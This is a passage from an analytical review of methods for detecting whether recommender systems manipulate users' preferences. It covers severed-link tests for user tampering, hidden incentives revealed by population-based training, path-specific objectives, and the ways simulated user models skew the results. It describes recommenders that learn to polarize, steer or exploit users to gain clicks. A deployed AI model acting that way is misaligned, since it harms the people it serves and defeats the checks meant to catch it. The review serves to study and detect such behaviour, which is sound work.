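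Taken literally, the definition is also too easy to satisfy, because a difference in a single state is enough. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention small variations between retrained copies of the same policy, so even two copies trained on identical users could differ enough to satisfy it. A fair test would train several policies with the link and several without it, then check whether policies differ more between the two groups than within each group.

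The definition also flags policies that respond to changes in the user without aiming to cause them. Suppose a glitch makes the myopic policy in the running example show one politics item, which raises the user's interest in politics to 1. The slate of cooking and politics would now get more immediate clicks, so the policy switches to it. A myopic policy trained with the link severed would stay with travel. Because the two policies choose different slates in that state, the definition counts the first as exploiting user tampering, even though it gives no weight to later clicks. Comparing the policies only in states that each reaches by its own choices would solve this case, but not one where the policy changes the user by accident and then adapts.

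Ward and colleagues' definition of intention is more specific. Roughly, a system intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been at least as good had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the running example, suppose that showing travel in round one would also raise interest in politics by 1. The recommender could then show travel first and politics afterwards, getting 0.814 + 0.845 + 0.910 = 2.569 clicks, more than the 2.543 it gets from showing politics throughout. The raised interest is therefore an intended outcome of the long-horizon policy's choice to open with politics. If politics also kept the user awake without affecting clicks, guaranteeing the same loss of sleep from travel would not make travel a better choice, so the lost sleep is a side effect.

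This test can examine effects on preferences one at a time, whereas severing the link removes them all at once. But the test doesn't count harm that a system could foresee and didn't need. Inferring intention from behaviour also requires assumptions about how well the system adapts. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition matches the one based on the system's own model of the world only if the system responds optimally to changes in its environment and changes its behaviour only to gain reward. A partly trained recommender may not meet either condition.

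Both tests give a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is always 0 for variables the system can't influence. Any policy can appear to pursue a goal if the goal is to do whatever that policy does. The measure avoids this by allowing goals that concern outcomes and not the system's own actions. So far the experiments cover only small problems.

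*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively. It also argues that behaviour produced by optimising each step locally need not be optimal over the whole sequence. A test that looks for optimal steering could therefore miss a recommender that steers its users suboptimally.

### Training methods that reveal a hidden incentive

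Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study how an incentive can exist without the training method being able to detect it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, for instance by changing users' interests or driving some users away. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if causing the shift would improve performance, revealed if a sufficiently capable learner would come to act on it, and pursued if the learner does act on it.

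Deliberately simple problems called unit tests can check whether learning methods reveal incentives. One is a prediction task with two targets, both of which average 0, so the best immediate prediction for each is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Moving that prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error. If the other target has a variance of 1, its expected squared error at the next step falls by 1. A learner that minimized only the current step's error would keep predicting 0.

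The other unit test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Steady cooperation earns 0 per round and steady defection earns −0.5. A myopic learner should defect, so cooperation is a sign that training has revealed a long-term incentive. A recommender makes the same trade-off when it shows unpopular content now to make the user easier to please later.

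Ordinary learning methods nearly always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, especially when replacement was frequent, even though each learner was still myopic. One reason is that selection compares results over a longer period than any single learner optimizes over. Another is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to be doing well when selection happens.

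That correlation can also mislead a single learner. With γ = 0 and no population, Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had to choose its starting conditions to get this result. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will ignore the later effects of its actions, which is a reason to test supposedly myopic recommenders too.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner to arrive. In both unit tests, this brought failures close to the level without population-based training, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

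### Users who change and users who leave

In the same paper, Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training in a simulated news service where users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues later reused this simulation. At each step, the program draws a user type, with loyal types more likely to appear. A neural network predicts which article the user will click on and places an article at the top of the page. The user's loyalty then changes according to how much that article interested them. Krueger and colleagues measured the change in interests by cosine distance and the change in the mix of users by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matched random seeds.

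Population-based training produced more accurate predictions, faster change on both measures, and a larger overall change in interests. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. A distance metric that tracked each user's preferences would miss much of this, because a service's task can also become easier when users it predicts badly leave.

More accurate recommenders change these users faster anyway, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the methods at equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training, and at low accuracy it caused less. They conclude that only fairly strong learners act on the incentive. This is reasonable evidence, but the shift itself partly determines accuracy, because users who have become more uniform are easier to predict. A more direct test would run population-based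 training on users who couldn't change, then compare the recommendations.

Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations for one may not suit another. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and found that swapping reduced drift early on by slowing down learning, but later increased it by improving accuracy. A shorter simulation would have made swapping look effective.

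### Rewards that ignore one path

Farquhar and colleagues' alternative is the method described earlier, which computes rewards from baseline preferences. They call it a path-specific objective because it counts an action's effects on the reward only if they don't pass through a chosen part of the world, called the delicate state. In the news simulation, this state is the users' preferences.

In one example of a path-specific objective, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective is rewarded as if the person were still in place, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

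A recommender trained this way could adapt to a change in a user's interests without having an incentive to cause it. In the running example, suppose it scores future clicks as if the user's interest in politics will stay at its current value. It shows cooking and travel while that interest is 0, but switches to cooking and politics if a friend raises it to 1. A penalty on distance from initial preferences would instead give the recommender an incentive to resist the change. The literal severed-link definition would flag this recommender, as it flags the myopic policy, because a policy trained on users who never change wouldn't learn to make the switch.

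The agent can still benefit from its own mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, because it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. A recommender that experiments with random content could similarly benefit from a change in its users that it had no incentive to cause.

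In the news simulation, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in preferences but had no appreciable effect on the drift in loyalty. Farquhar and colleagues intended this. They left loyalty out of the delicate state because they consider it legitimate to build loyalty through good service. Krueger and colleagues, however, see the same change in the user base as a problem, because they treat driving away unpredictable users as one way a recommender can cheat.

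A real platform would also struggle to calculate the objective, which combines the reward from what the user saw with the preferences the same user would have had after seeing something else. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond one time step without further assumptions. A simulator can calculate them because its author wrote the rules for how users change.

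### A chess lesson and a dieting video

A hypothetical chess app can show a beginner either a lesson or a puzzle in each of three rounds. The beginner clicks on lessons with probability 0.3 and on puzzles with probability 0.4. One lesson raises the probability for puzzles to 0.7, because the beginner can now solve them. Showing only puzzles yields 1.2 clicks on average, while showing a lesson and then two puzzles yields 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.7.

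If lessons had no effect, starting with one would earn only 1.1, so a policy trained with the link severed would show only puzzles. Like the recommender that polarized its users, the app fails the severed-link comparison because it accepts fewer clicks now to get more from a changed user later. Treating the beginner's skill as delicate would make the app stop teaching. Krueger and colleagues recognise that a system can be right to change its own inputs, giving the example of a collision alarm that makes drivers crash less often. None of these tests can separate such cases from manipulation, because that requires a judgment about the change itself.

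The opposite error occurs when the content that appeals most to a user now also harms them over time. Suppose someone clicks on dieting videos with probability 0.5 and on cooking videos with probability 0.4, and each dieting video shown raises the probability of clicking on the next one by 0.1. Dieting videos are the better choice in every state, whether or not the user can change, so the two policies are identical and the severed-link comparison finds no tampering. Yet the user develops an unhealthy obsession, and the recommender profits from the change, getting an expected 1.8 clicks over three rounds instead of the 1.5 it would get from someone who didn't change.

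Removing the incentive wouldn't help this user either. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing it makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence rarely does harm unless it is aimed at changing that state. Their simulated users don't meet this condition, since even random recommendations change them. The myopic policy in Carroll and colleagues' safe-shift study, which doesn't plan ahead, also pushed its users towards 270°. In cases like these, evidence of harm has to come from what happened to the user.

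## How the simulated user model shapes the result

Every metric in a simulation depends on the user model. Preference distances use the preferences stored in it, gap metrics use its clicks and its welfare function, and predictability measures use its choice probabilities. Tests on the policy depend on it too, because the policy learned from the model's responses. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, for example, tampering could increase the recommender's reward only because the experimenters wrote a rule by which opposing articles polarize simulated users.

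### Where a simulated user's preferences come from

| Kind of user | What counts as a true preference | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Numbers that the experimenter assigns | By a formula that the experimenter chose |
| Model learned from logs | The network's prediction of what the user would choose, or a hidden preference inferred from past choices | In whatever way the log suggests as new clicks join the history |
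| Language-model agent | A persona described in the prompt, often a summary of a real person's history | Through text added to the agent's memory, or numbers that a separate program updates |

A hand-written user's preferences follow rules the experimenter chose. A learned model takes its rules from real behaviour, but it can be unreliable under a recommendation policy unlike the ones that produced its training data. Its "preferences" may also be little more than predicted clicks, as in Mirror's game experiment. With a language-model agent, the agent's choices may drift away from a fixed persona, and the experimenter then has to decide whether the persona or the choices show what the agent prefers.

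### Two feeds that trade places

A metric can give opposite results for the same policies depending on the simulation's rule for how users' preferences change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns several psychological effects into such rules. These include mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them often, and hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to a personal set point.

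Mere exposure: new preference = old preference + γ · (item shown − old preference)

Hedonic adaptation: new preference = old preference + γ · (set point − old preference)

Here γ sets the speed of change. Suppose a user's interest in politics is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One policy shows a politics video every round, which counts as 1, and another shows general news, which counts as 0.5. With γ = 0.1 for each effect and a set point of 0, ten rounds give these distances:

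| How the user changes | Politics feed, from the start | News feed, from the start | Politics feed, from a user shown nothing | News feed, from a user shown nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Both effects | 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

If the simulated user is subject only to mere exposure, the before-and-after distance is larger for the politics feed than for the news feed. If hedonic adaptation also operates, the politics feed sustains an interest that the user would otherwise have lost, so its distance is 0 and the news feed looks worse. Comparing with a user who was shown nothing avoids this reversal. But under hedonic adaptation alone, every policy scores 0 on that comparison, because what the recommender shows has no effect on the user's interests.

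Curmei and colleagues report a similar reversal in a simulation with 1,000 items. Their "persistent" recommender shows only items that lie in the direction its estimate of the user's preferences has just moved. When simulated users have fixed preferences, it offers a worse trade-off between engagement and diversity than an ordinary recommender that picks items by the logit rule. When preferences change through mere exposure, it does better on both measures, because it keeps users' preferences circling through the space of tastes. An analyst who looked only at engagement and the entropy of consumption would then prefer the recommender designed to change users' preferences.

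### What psychology can settle

A designer who bases a simulated user's rules on psychology could cite evidence that repetition makes people like something more or evidence that it makes them like it less. In one advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. In experiments on hedonic adaptation, however, people's liking for a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and their liking for paintings fell by about 12 points over three short viewings.

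The hedonic rule also fits this evidence only loosely. In the experiments, people's liking for something fell as they kept seeing or hearing it, whereas the rule moves preferences towards the set point whatever the recommender shows. Under a rule closer to the evidence, the politics feed would reduce interest in politics.

A third rule, for operant conditioning, moves users towards items that are better than they expected and away from disappointing ones. The printed formula reverses the sign of the surprise, but the described results follow the intended rule. Under a recommender that always shows the top-scoring item, users swing between enthusiasm and boredom, so a before-and-after distance depends on when the simulation stops. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature and treat them as a prediction to check against data from a real platform.

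They did not run that check on any of their rules, but their approach exposes weak assumptions. They consider it implausible that interest grows without limit, which counts against the politics rule in the running example. They also object that the safe-shift study borrowed its preference dynamics from an economic theory without discussing whether the theory applies to recommender systems. They note that audits of real platforms have not found the strong polarization that theoretical models imply.

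### A deliberately wrong choice model

Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested how much their estimates worsen when the analyst misunderstands how users choose. They gave their preference-estimating network wrong values of β, which sets how strictly choices follow scores. The network then predicted users' next preferences and choices in held-out sessions, and they compared it with a random predictor and with exact inference by a program given the true preference dynamics.

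The predictions remained close to those of exact inference when the choice model was moderately wrong, but larger errors in β made them worse. The network was also worse at predicting held-out choices when the choice model was less accurate. A platform can observe choices but not preferences, so it could compare several choice models and keep the one that best predicts held-out choices.

The test changed only β and kept the logit form. It also checked the preference estimates, not the distances computed from them, and a model can predict choices well without determining those distances. Suppose interest in politics rises from 0 to 3 and β = 1, as in the running example. A model with every score halved and β = 2 predicts exactly the same choices, but interest in politics now rises from 0 to 1.5. With a cut-off of 2 units, this user counts as manipulated only under the first model. Many simulators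 have this ambiguity, but Carroll and colleagues avoid it by giving every preference vector a length of 1.

A learned user model can also favour policies trained inside it. The penalized policy trained on the simulated users had a true total of 16.05 across the three engagement scores, compared with 15.52 for the one trained inside the learned model. The learned model estimated these totals at 14.87 and 15.15, reversing the order. Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the ranking of policies, but this holds only between penalized and unpenalized policies, not between these two. A recommender trained inside a learned model can exploit that model's errors, so a separate model should evaluate it.

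### One choice rule for 2,461 people

Most simulations give all users the same choice rule. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) compared 14 such rules with the behaviour of 2,461 people who rated films on MovieLens from 2008 to 2010. The simulation started from the first year's ratings, then ran five recommenders for 24 rounds of 30 days, retraining them each round. One measure was the share of rounds in which a simulated user chose at least one film that the real person rated highly in the same 30 days. The other was the similarity between the simulated and real users' final mixes of genres, where 1 means identical.

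Exact matches were rare. Even the best combination of recommender and choice rule averaged 0.042, or about one match every 24 rounds, which is unsurprising with nearly 14,000 films. Genre similarity was much higher, but no rule suited everyone. With ItemKNN, a recommender that suggests films similar to those a person has already liked, the most successful rule was the best fit for only 25.8 per cent of users. The rule with the most exact matches was the worst fit by genre for 43.3 per cent of users.

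Ungruh and colleagues assigned each user the rule that had fitted them best under ItemKNN, which improved genre similarity under three of the four other recommenders. They conclude that simulations should model individual differences. This is plausible, but the improvement over the best single rule was at most 0.005, and they chose each user's rule using the same two years of behaviour that they then tried to match.

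The rule that fitted genres best may also have done so because its simulated users pick so few films. As printed, its formula has a user pick about a third of a film per round on average, compared with 3.4 films under the rule that fitted worst. The real users averaged 2.09 ratings. A simulated user who picks hardly any films keeps almost the same genre mix as the real history they started with. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of choices affects their measures.

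A preference distance can exaggerate a recommender's influence if the choice rule makes simulated users consume too much, or hide it if the rule makes them consume too little. Averaging the distance over all users may conceal both errors.

### One line of code

Results can reverse even when the user model stays the same. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, replicated the homogenization simulation by Chaney and colleagues. The original simulation paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar. The replication at first paired users by their true preferences, because those pairs stay the same throughout the simulation and across recommenders. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds.

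With pairs based on true preferences, matrix factorization and attribute matching made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. With the original pairs, which match users the recommender itself rates as similar, both made users more alike than the ideal did. These averages come from 400 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that a recommender tends to show the same items to users it rates as similar, so the items shown to its own pairs overlap heavily. Both definitions are reasonable, but the original measures whether the recommender homogenizes the people it groups together, while the alternative measures whether it homogenizes people who really have similar tastes.

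Winecoff and colleagues argue that researchers should hold simulations to the standards of experiments, with shared definitions, common core metrics and open code. They took months to replicate this simulation and one other, even though both papers described their methods in detail.

A simulation doesn't always need to be realistic. In the 1950s, American army engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to predict what a proposed dam would do, so they calibrated it with measurements from the bay. Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation has little realistic detail, but it shows that one simple preference is enough to produce segregation. The user-tampering experiment is closer to Schelling's model. It shows that a learner can discover and use a way of polarizing people if one exists, but it can't show how strongly a real feed polarizes anyone.

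### Language-model users who accept too much

Instructions unrelated to taste affect what language-model agents choose, even though these agents can read a film's description and decide whether it suits their persona without a hand-written rule. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, whose prompts include an activity level that is supposed to determine only how long an agent browses.

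The experimenters raised the activity of low-activity agents without changing the preferences in their prompts. Each agent received a list of 20 items, four to a page, with the best matches first. On the same pages, the more active agents chose items that fitted their personas less well. The table gives Agent4Rec's results on film data for two mixtures of well-matched and poorly matched items.

| Good to poor items | Activity | Pages viewed | Satisfaction score |
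|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| 1 to 1 | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| 1 to 9 | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 1 to 9 | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

An agent's activity level affects its reported satisfaction far more than the quality of its recommendations does. Highly active agents given mostly poor items report twice the satisfaction of less active agents given a much better list. In Agent4Rec, changing traits that are supposed to affect preferences had little effect on satisfaction.

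In the film data, more active real users gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.366. In data on CD purchases, the correlation was only −0.069. Kim and colleagues conclude that active people are more selective. Alternatively, people who rate many films may have already seen the ones they were most likely to enjoy. Neither dataset shows the agents' pattern, in which more active users are easier to please.

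An experimenter could easily mistake this pattern for manipulation. Suppose they simulate autoplay by raising the agents' activity, since autoplay keeps people watching. The agents click more, and a smaller share of their clicks goes to their initial favourites. Mirror's Manipulation Score would rise, and a distance based on consumption would show the agents moving away from their original tastes. Yet the personas are unchanged, and the agents have only followed an instruction to keep browsing. A gap metric based on their reported satisfaction would be misleading in the opposite direction, making autoplay look good for them.

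The same problem may affect the Bubble Escape Potential results, since Feng and colleagues' exploring agents were also more active. If activity also made the explorers accept items that didn't suit them, the recommender would have learned broader tastes from their choices. Their more varied feeds would then result partly from the activity setting and partly from the effort to explore.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to tell the agent whether each page meets a standard calculated from the user's real history. The agent must leave after two consecutive pages below that standard. This probably makes the agents more sensible, but it also brings back hand-written rules.

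### Psychological states as formulas

*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds more rules. Its agent has three internal states, each between 0 and 1: cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence (roughly, how well the content fits the user's self-image). After each item, fixed formulas calculate targets for satisfaction and self-congruence, and each of these two states moves 35 per cent of the way to its target. If the target stays at 0.80, satisfaction of 0.20 rises to 0.41 after one item and 0.55 after two. Cognitive reserve rises or falls by 35 per cent of the difference between an item's attractiveness and the fatigue it causes.

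Explicit states make it easier to see why an agent behaved as it did, but they also make it easier to mistake a formula for a finding about people. An item's popularity is one input to the satisfaction target. If that formula rewards popularity, a recommender trained on these agents could gain by showing popular items. A researcher might then report that it had learned to exploit people's need for social approval, when the simulation would show only that it had learned to show items the formula scores highly.

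Zhang and colleagues say the states are computational constructs, not measurements of human psychology. They reconstruct reference states by running real users' clicks through the same formulas, then compare the agents' states with these. A good match means that the agents behave consistently with the formulas, but it can't show that real users felt tired or satisfied at those moments.

### Ratings that follow the recommendation

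Direct evidence shows that recommendations affect what people say they like. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants saw a system's predicted rating for a television programme before watching and rating it. Their ratings moved towards the number they had seen, an effect known as anchoring, and they moved in proportion to how far the experimenters had shifted that number. The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they were not simply repeating any number they saw.

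Later work by the same group treats the effect as established. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) says that recommendations influence both people's ratings and their economic behaviour, and investigates whether different ways of displaying ratings can reduce the bias. *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* compares the anchoring effect of personal recommendations with that of average ratings from other users.

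These experiments are better evidence about people than any simulation, but they concern a different kind of influence from the one most simulators model. The displayed rating changed how people rated a programme they had just watched. That doesn't show that their tastes changed lastingly, or that seeing more of a topic makes people want more of it. The experimenters also chose the misleading ratings themselves, so the results don't show that a recommender would learn to mislead anyone.

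Anchoring can distort the metrics. Suppose someone would give a programme 3 stars on their own, but the system displays a prediction of 4.5 and they move an illustrative 30 per cent of the way towards it, reporting 3.45. The system's measured error falls from 1.5 to 1.05, although it has no new information about the person and their taste hasn't changed. If the platform then trains on these ratings, it will learn partly from its own predictions. The user would appear more predictable on a metric based on prediction accuracy, and a metric based on stated satisfaction would overstate how much they enjoyed the programme.

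### Checks that would justify trust

Testing a user model on choices it has not seen is a sensible minimum. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to pick the item that a real person had chosen from a list of five. Larger models generally did better, and training a small model on 1,024 real choices improved its accuracy considerably. But most public datasets don't record what else was on the person's screen, so for those datasets the researchers filled the lists with other items, some similar to the chosen one and some random. Identifying the real choice in such a list may be easier or harder than predicting the person's choice from the original list.

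If the same recommender produced both the training data and the held-out choices, a good result doesn't show that the user model can predict behaviour under a different one. A stronger test would train the model on data from people who used one recommender and test it on people randomly assigned to another. The test should follow the second group long enough to show whether the model predicts changes in behaviour as well as single choices.

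Several user models may fit about equally well, so the experimenter should compute the metric under each of them. In the example of the politics and news feeds, the before-and-after distance ranks the two feeds differently depending on the user model, so that ranking is unreliable. The comparison with a user shown nothing never ranks the news feed as worse, although it can't separate the two feeds under hedonic adaptation alone. If the verdict differs between plausible models, the experimenter should report the whole range of results.

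Known-answer tests check the metric itself, using simulations in which the experimenter already knows the correct result.

| Set-up | What a sound metric should show |
|---|---|
| Users whose preferences cannot change | No preference shift under any policy |
| Two copies of the same policy, with different random draws | No difference beyond chance |
| A random recommender, and users who do or don't try to change their feeds | No benefit from trying |
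| A policy written to push users towards a chosen point | A shift that grows as the policy pushes harder |
| The same recommender, with only the agents' activity level raised | No change in how manipulative the recommender appears |

Uncorrected rank-biased overlap would fail the test with fixed preferences, and Bubble Escape Potential failed the one with a random recommender. Each test needs only a few extra runs of an existing simulator.

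A metric that passes tests with known answers describes the simulated users correctly, but those users may still not resemble people. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) likewise warns that success in simulation doesn't justify claims of success in the real world. Experiments on people can supply some of the known answers needed to check the resemblance. For instance, researchers could show simulated viewers the altered ratings from the anchoring experiments. The viewers' own ratings should move in proportion to the alteration, and by a different amount when they have less reason to trust the system.

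## Ordinary influence and manipulation scored by the same metrics

A metric can pass every known-answer test and still give a good teacher the same score as a manipulator. Scoring a few contrasting cases with each kind of metric shows which cases it fails to distinguish and which it fails to detect.

### Five recommenders, one set of users

The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred users each start with a 0.40 probability of clicking on an item about chess. Without any influence from a recommender, each would drift to 0.50. Each user also has an endorsed value, the click probability they would approve of after thinking it over with full information. Five recommenders each start with an identical copy of these users.

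- Teaching: the recommender offers good lessons. Users reach 0.70 and endorse 0.70.
- Steering: the recommender uses streak counters that make people dread missing a day. Users reach 0.70 but endorse only 0.50.
- Holding still: the recommender never shows chess. Users stay at 0.40 and endorse 0.50.
- Targeting: 95 users drift to 0.50 as they would have anyway, but the recommender pushes five vulnerable ones to 1.00. All of them endorse 0.50.
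- Decoy layout: preferences drift to 0.50 unaided, but placing chess items next to worse alternatives raises the click probability to 0.65. Users endorse 0.50.

| Metric | Teaching | Steering | Holding still | Targeting | Decoy layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift from start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Mean distance from unaided drift | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
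| Mean click entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Clicks minus endorsed value | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.025 | 0.15 |

Teaching ties with steering for the largest shift from the start, the largest distance from unaided drift and the most predictable users. Any cut-off on these three metrics that classifies teaching as harmless therefore classifies all the other cases as harmless too, even if teaching is the only harmless one.

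When the recommender holds users still, the shift from the start is 0, even though the recommender has kept everyone from an interest they would have welcomed. For the decoy layout, the shift is 0.10, but all of it would have happened anyway. Measuring from unaided drift corrects both figures, so it detects the recommender that holds users still but misses the decoy layout. The standard deviation detects only targeting, and it would be the same if the five users had come to love chess at a local club.

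The absolute gap between clicks and endorsed value does best, since it is 0 for teaching and above 0 for everything else. An analyst who looked only for excess clicks, as Zhu and colleagues do in the click term of their Manipulation Score, would miss holding still, where clicks fall below endorsed value. The gap for targeting is also small enough that noise could hide it. The comparison unfairly favors this metric because the example supplies the endorsed values.

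Keeping users' preferences from changing isn't always wrong. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any requests she later makes for unhealthy food. A student might likewise ask the app to hide chess until her exams are over. Her endorsed value would then be 0.40 and the gap would be 0, but the distance from unaided drift would still be 0.10, which would be a false positive.

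### Why the path of preferences can't separate teaching from steering

Suppose the click probability, measured weekly, is 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 under both teaching and steering. A preference-based metric is computed only from the complete record of every user's preferences under the tested recommender and the corresponding record under whatever baseline the analyst chooses. Both records are the same for teaching and steering, so the metric must give the two cases the same score.

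The problem arises whether M is a Euclidean distance, a rank overlap, a variance or a neural network trained on thousands of labelled examples. It also arises with entropy, which depends on the same click probabilities. Better data wouldn't solve it, because the argument already assumes that the analyst knows everyone's preferences at every moment, including what they would have been without the recommender.

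If real teaching and steering rarely follow identical paths, the path is useful evidence of which one occurred, though not proof. Interest that comes from lessons might outlast the recommender, while interest that depends on streak counters might collapse as soon as the counters disappear. But people forget lessons, and some bad habits last for years. Training a recommender with a penalty on paths that look like steering would also favor steering that follows the path of a good lesson.

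Another response is to record more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects how a person evaluates things, including beliefs and emotions, and they note that methods for learning preferences from behaviour usually mix these together. A simulator that recorded them separately might show that lessons give users more accurate beliefs about chess, while streak counters make them anxious. However, somebody would have to decide which beliefs are accurate and how much anxiety is acceptable. The metric could also fail to flag a recommender that steers people by choosing which true facts to show them.

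### Endorsement on reflection

In the example, the difference between teaching and steering depends on what users endorse. A researcher could try to measure this by explaining to users how and why their interest changed, giving them time to think, and then asking how much chess they want in their lives.

The answer may depend on when the researcher asks, because people can come to approve of how a system changed them, as Bob did after he came to believe conspiracy theories. If streak counters changed users' standards in the same way, their endorsed value would rise to 0.70. The gap for steering would fall to 0, and its column in the table would be identical to the one for teaching.

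Asking in advance avoids this problem, but beginners who have never played a good game might endorse only 0.50. Teaching would then have a gap of 0.20, the same as steering. One could instead ask similar people who learned chess elsewhere, since they know what the game is like and this recommender hasn't influenced them. But people who took up chess on their own are probably the ones who like it most.

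Relying on reflection also gives one version of a person authority over the others, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that choosing which one requires a value judgment. A system that serves the chosen version can still push the person away from that version, as with Derek, the would-be poet.

In four of the five cases, the example also assumes that people endorse exactly the click probability they would have reached without a recommender. But real people sometimes regret changes that no recommender caused. Someone who drifts into gambling on their own might endorse a much lower click probability than the one they reach. There would be a gap between the two even if a recommender had no effect on this person.

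### Disclosure of the influence

A different test is to tell users what the recommender is doing and see whether it still influences them. A student will probably continue her lessons after learning that an app chose them to make her enjoy chess, but a user may switch off a streak counter if he learns that it exists to make him anxious.

The result can be expressed as the share of the effect that disclosure removes. Suppose users would drift to 0.50 without the recommender, and steering takes them to 0.70 when they don't know about it but only to 0.52 when they do. Disclosure then removes 0.18 of the 0.20 that the recommender added, or 90 per cent. If teaching has the same 0.20 effect on students, and the same explanation leaves them at 0.68, disclosure removes only 10 per cent of the effect.

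Some manipulation would pass this test, since guilt trips work even when they are obvious. For example, an app could announce that its mascot will be sad if the user stops playing. The test would also wrongly flag some harmless influence. A listener might enjoy discovering jazz by chance but resist it after reading that a music service had planned the discovery.

In most simulations, the experimenter would have to write a rule for how disclosure changes users' responses, and that rule would determine the test's result. A language-model agent can read the explanation, but the experimenter would need to compare its reaction with those of real people.

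### The severed link

Kasirzadeh and Evans's severed-link comparison tests whether the recommender would have learned a different policy if its recommendations couldn't change users' preferences. The result depends on how the recommender came to act as it does, which the example doesn't specify.

| Case | The test flags the recommender if | The test clears the recommender if |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | It gives up clicks during lessons to get more from better players later | Lessons get the most clicks anyway, or a person fixed the curriculum |
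| Steering | It accepts fewer clicks at first to build a habit | Streak counters get the most clicks from the start |
| Holding still | It hides chess because chess players would click less overall | Other topics get more clicks from users who are at 0.40 |
| Targeting | It treats the five users differently because it can change them | The items that change them are also the ones they click most now |
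| Decoy layout | Never | Always, since the layout works without changing preferences |

The comparison is therefore certain to miss the decoy layout. It does have an advantage in detecting targeted manipulation. A different choice in a single state is enough to meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, so the 95 unaffected users can't dilute the result. Averaging over states to make the test less sensitive to training noise would remove this advantage.

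The result also depends on how strongly the simulated users respond, as it did with the polarization rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. If streak counters raised later clicks by slightly less, a recommender might never learn to use them, and it would pass the test.

Sometimes the comparison flags the better of two recommenders. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a system that can show clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes people lose trust in what it recommends. Suppose honest articles get 0.5 clicks per round, while clickbait gets 0.6 at first and only 0.3 once users are disillusioned. Over three rounds, honest articles earn 1.5 clicks and clickbait earns 1.2, so a policy that plans ahead avoids clickbait. With the link severed, users never lose trust, clickbait earns 1.8, and training produces a policy that shows it. The two policies differ, so the test flags the recommender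 for protecting its users' trust. A myopic recommender shows clickbait either way and passes. (This assumes that trust counts as a preference, which seems fair, since Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.)

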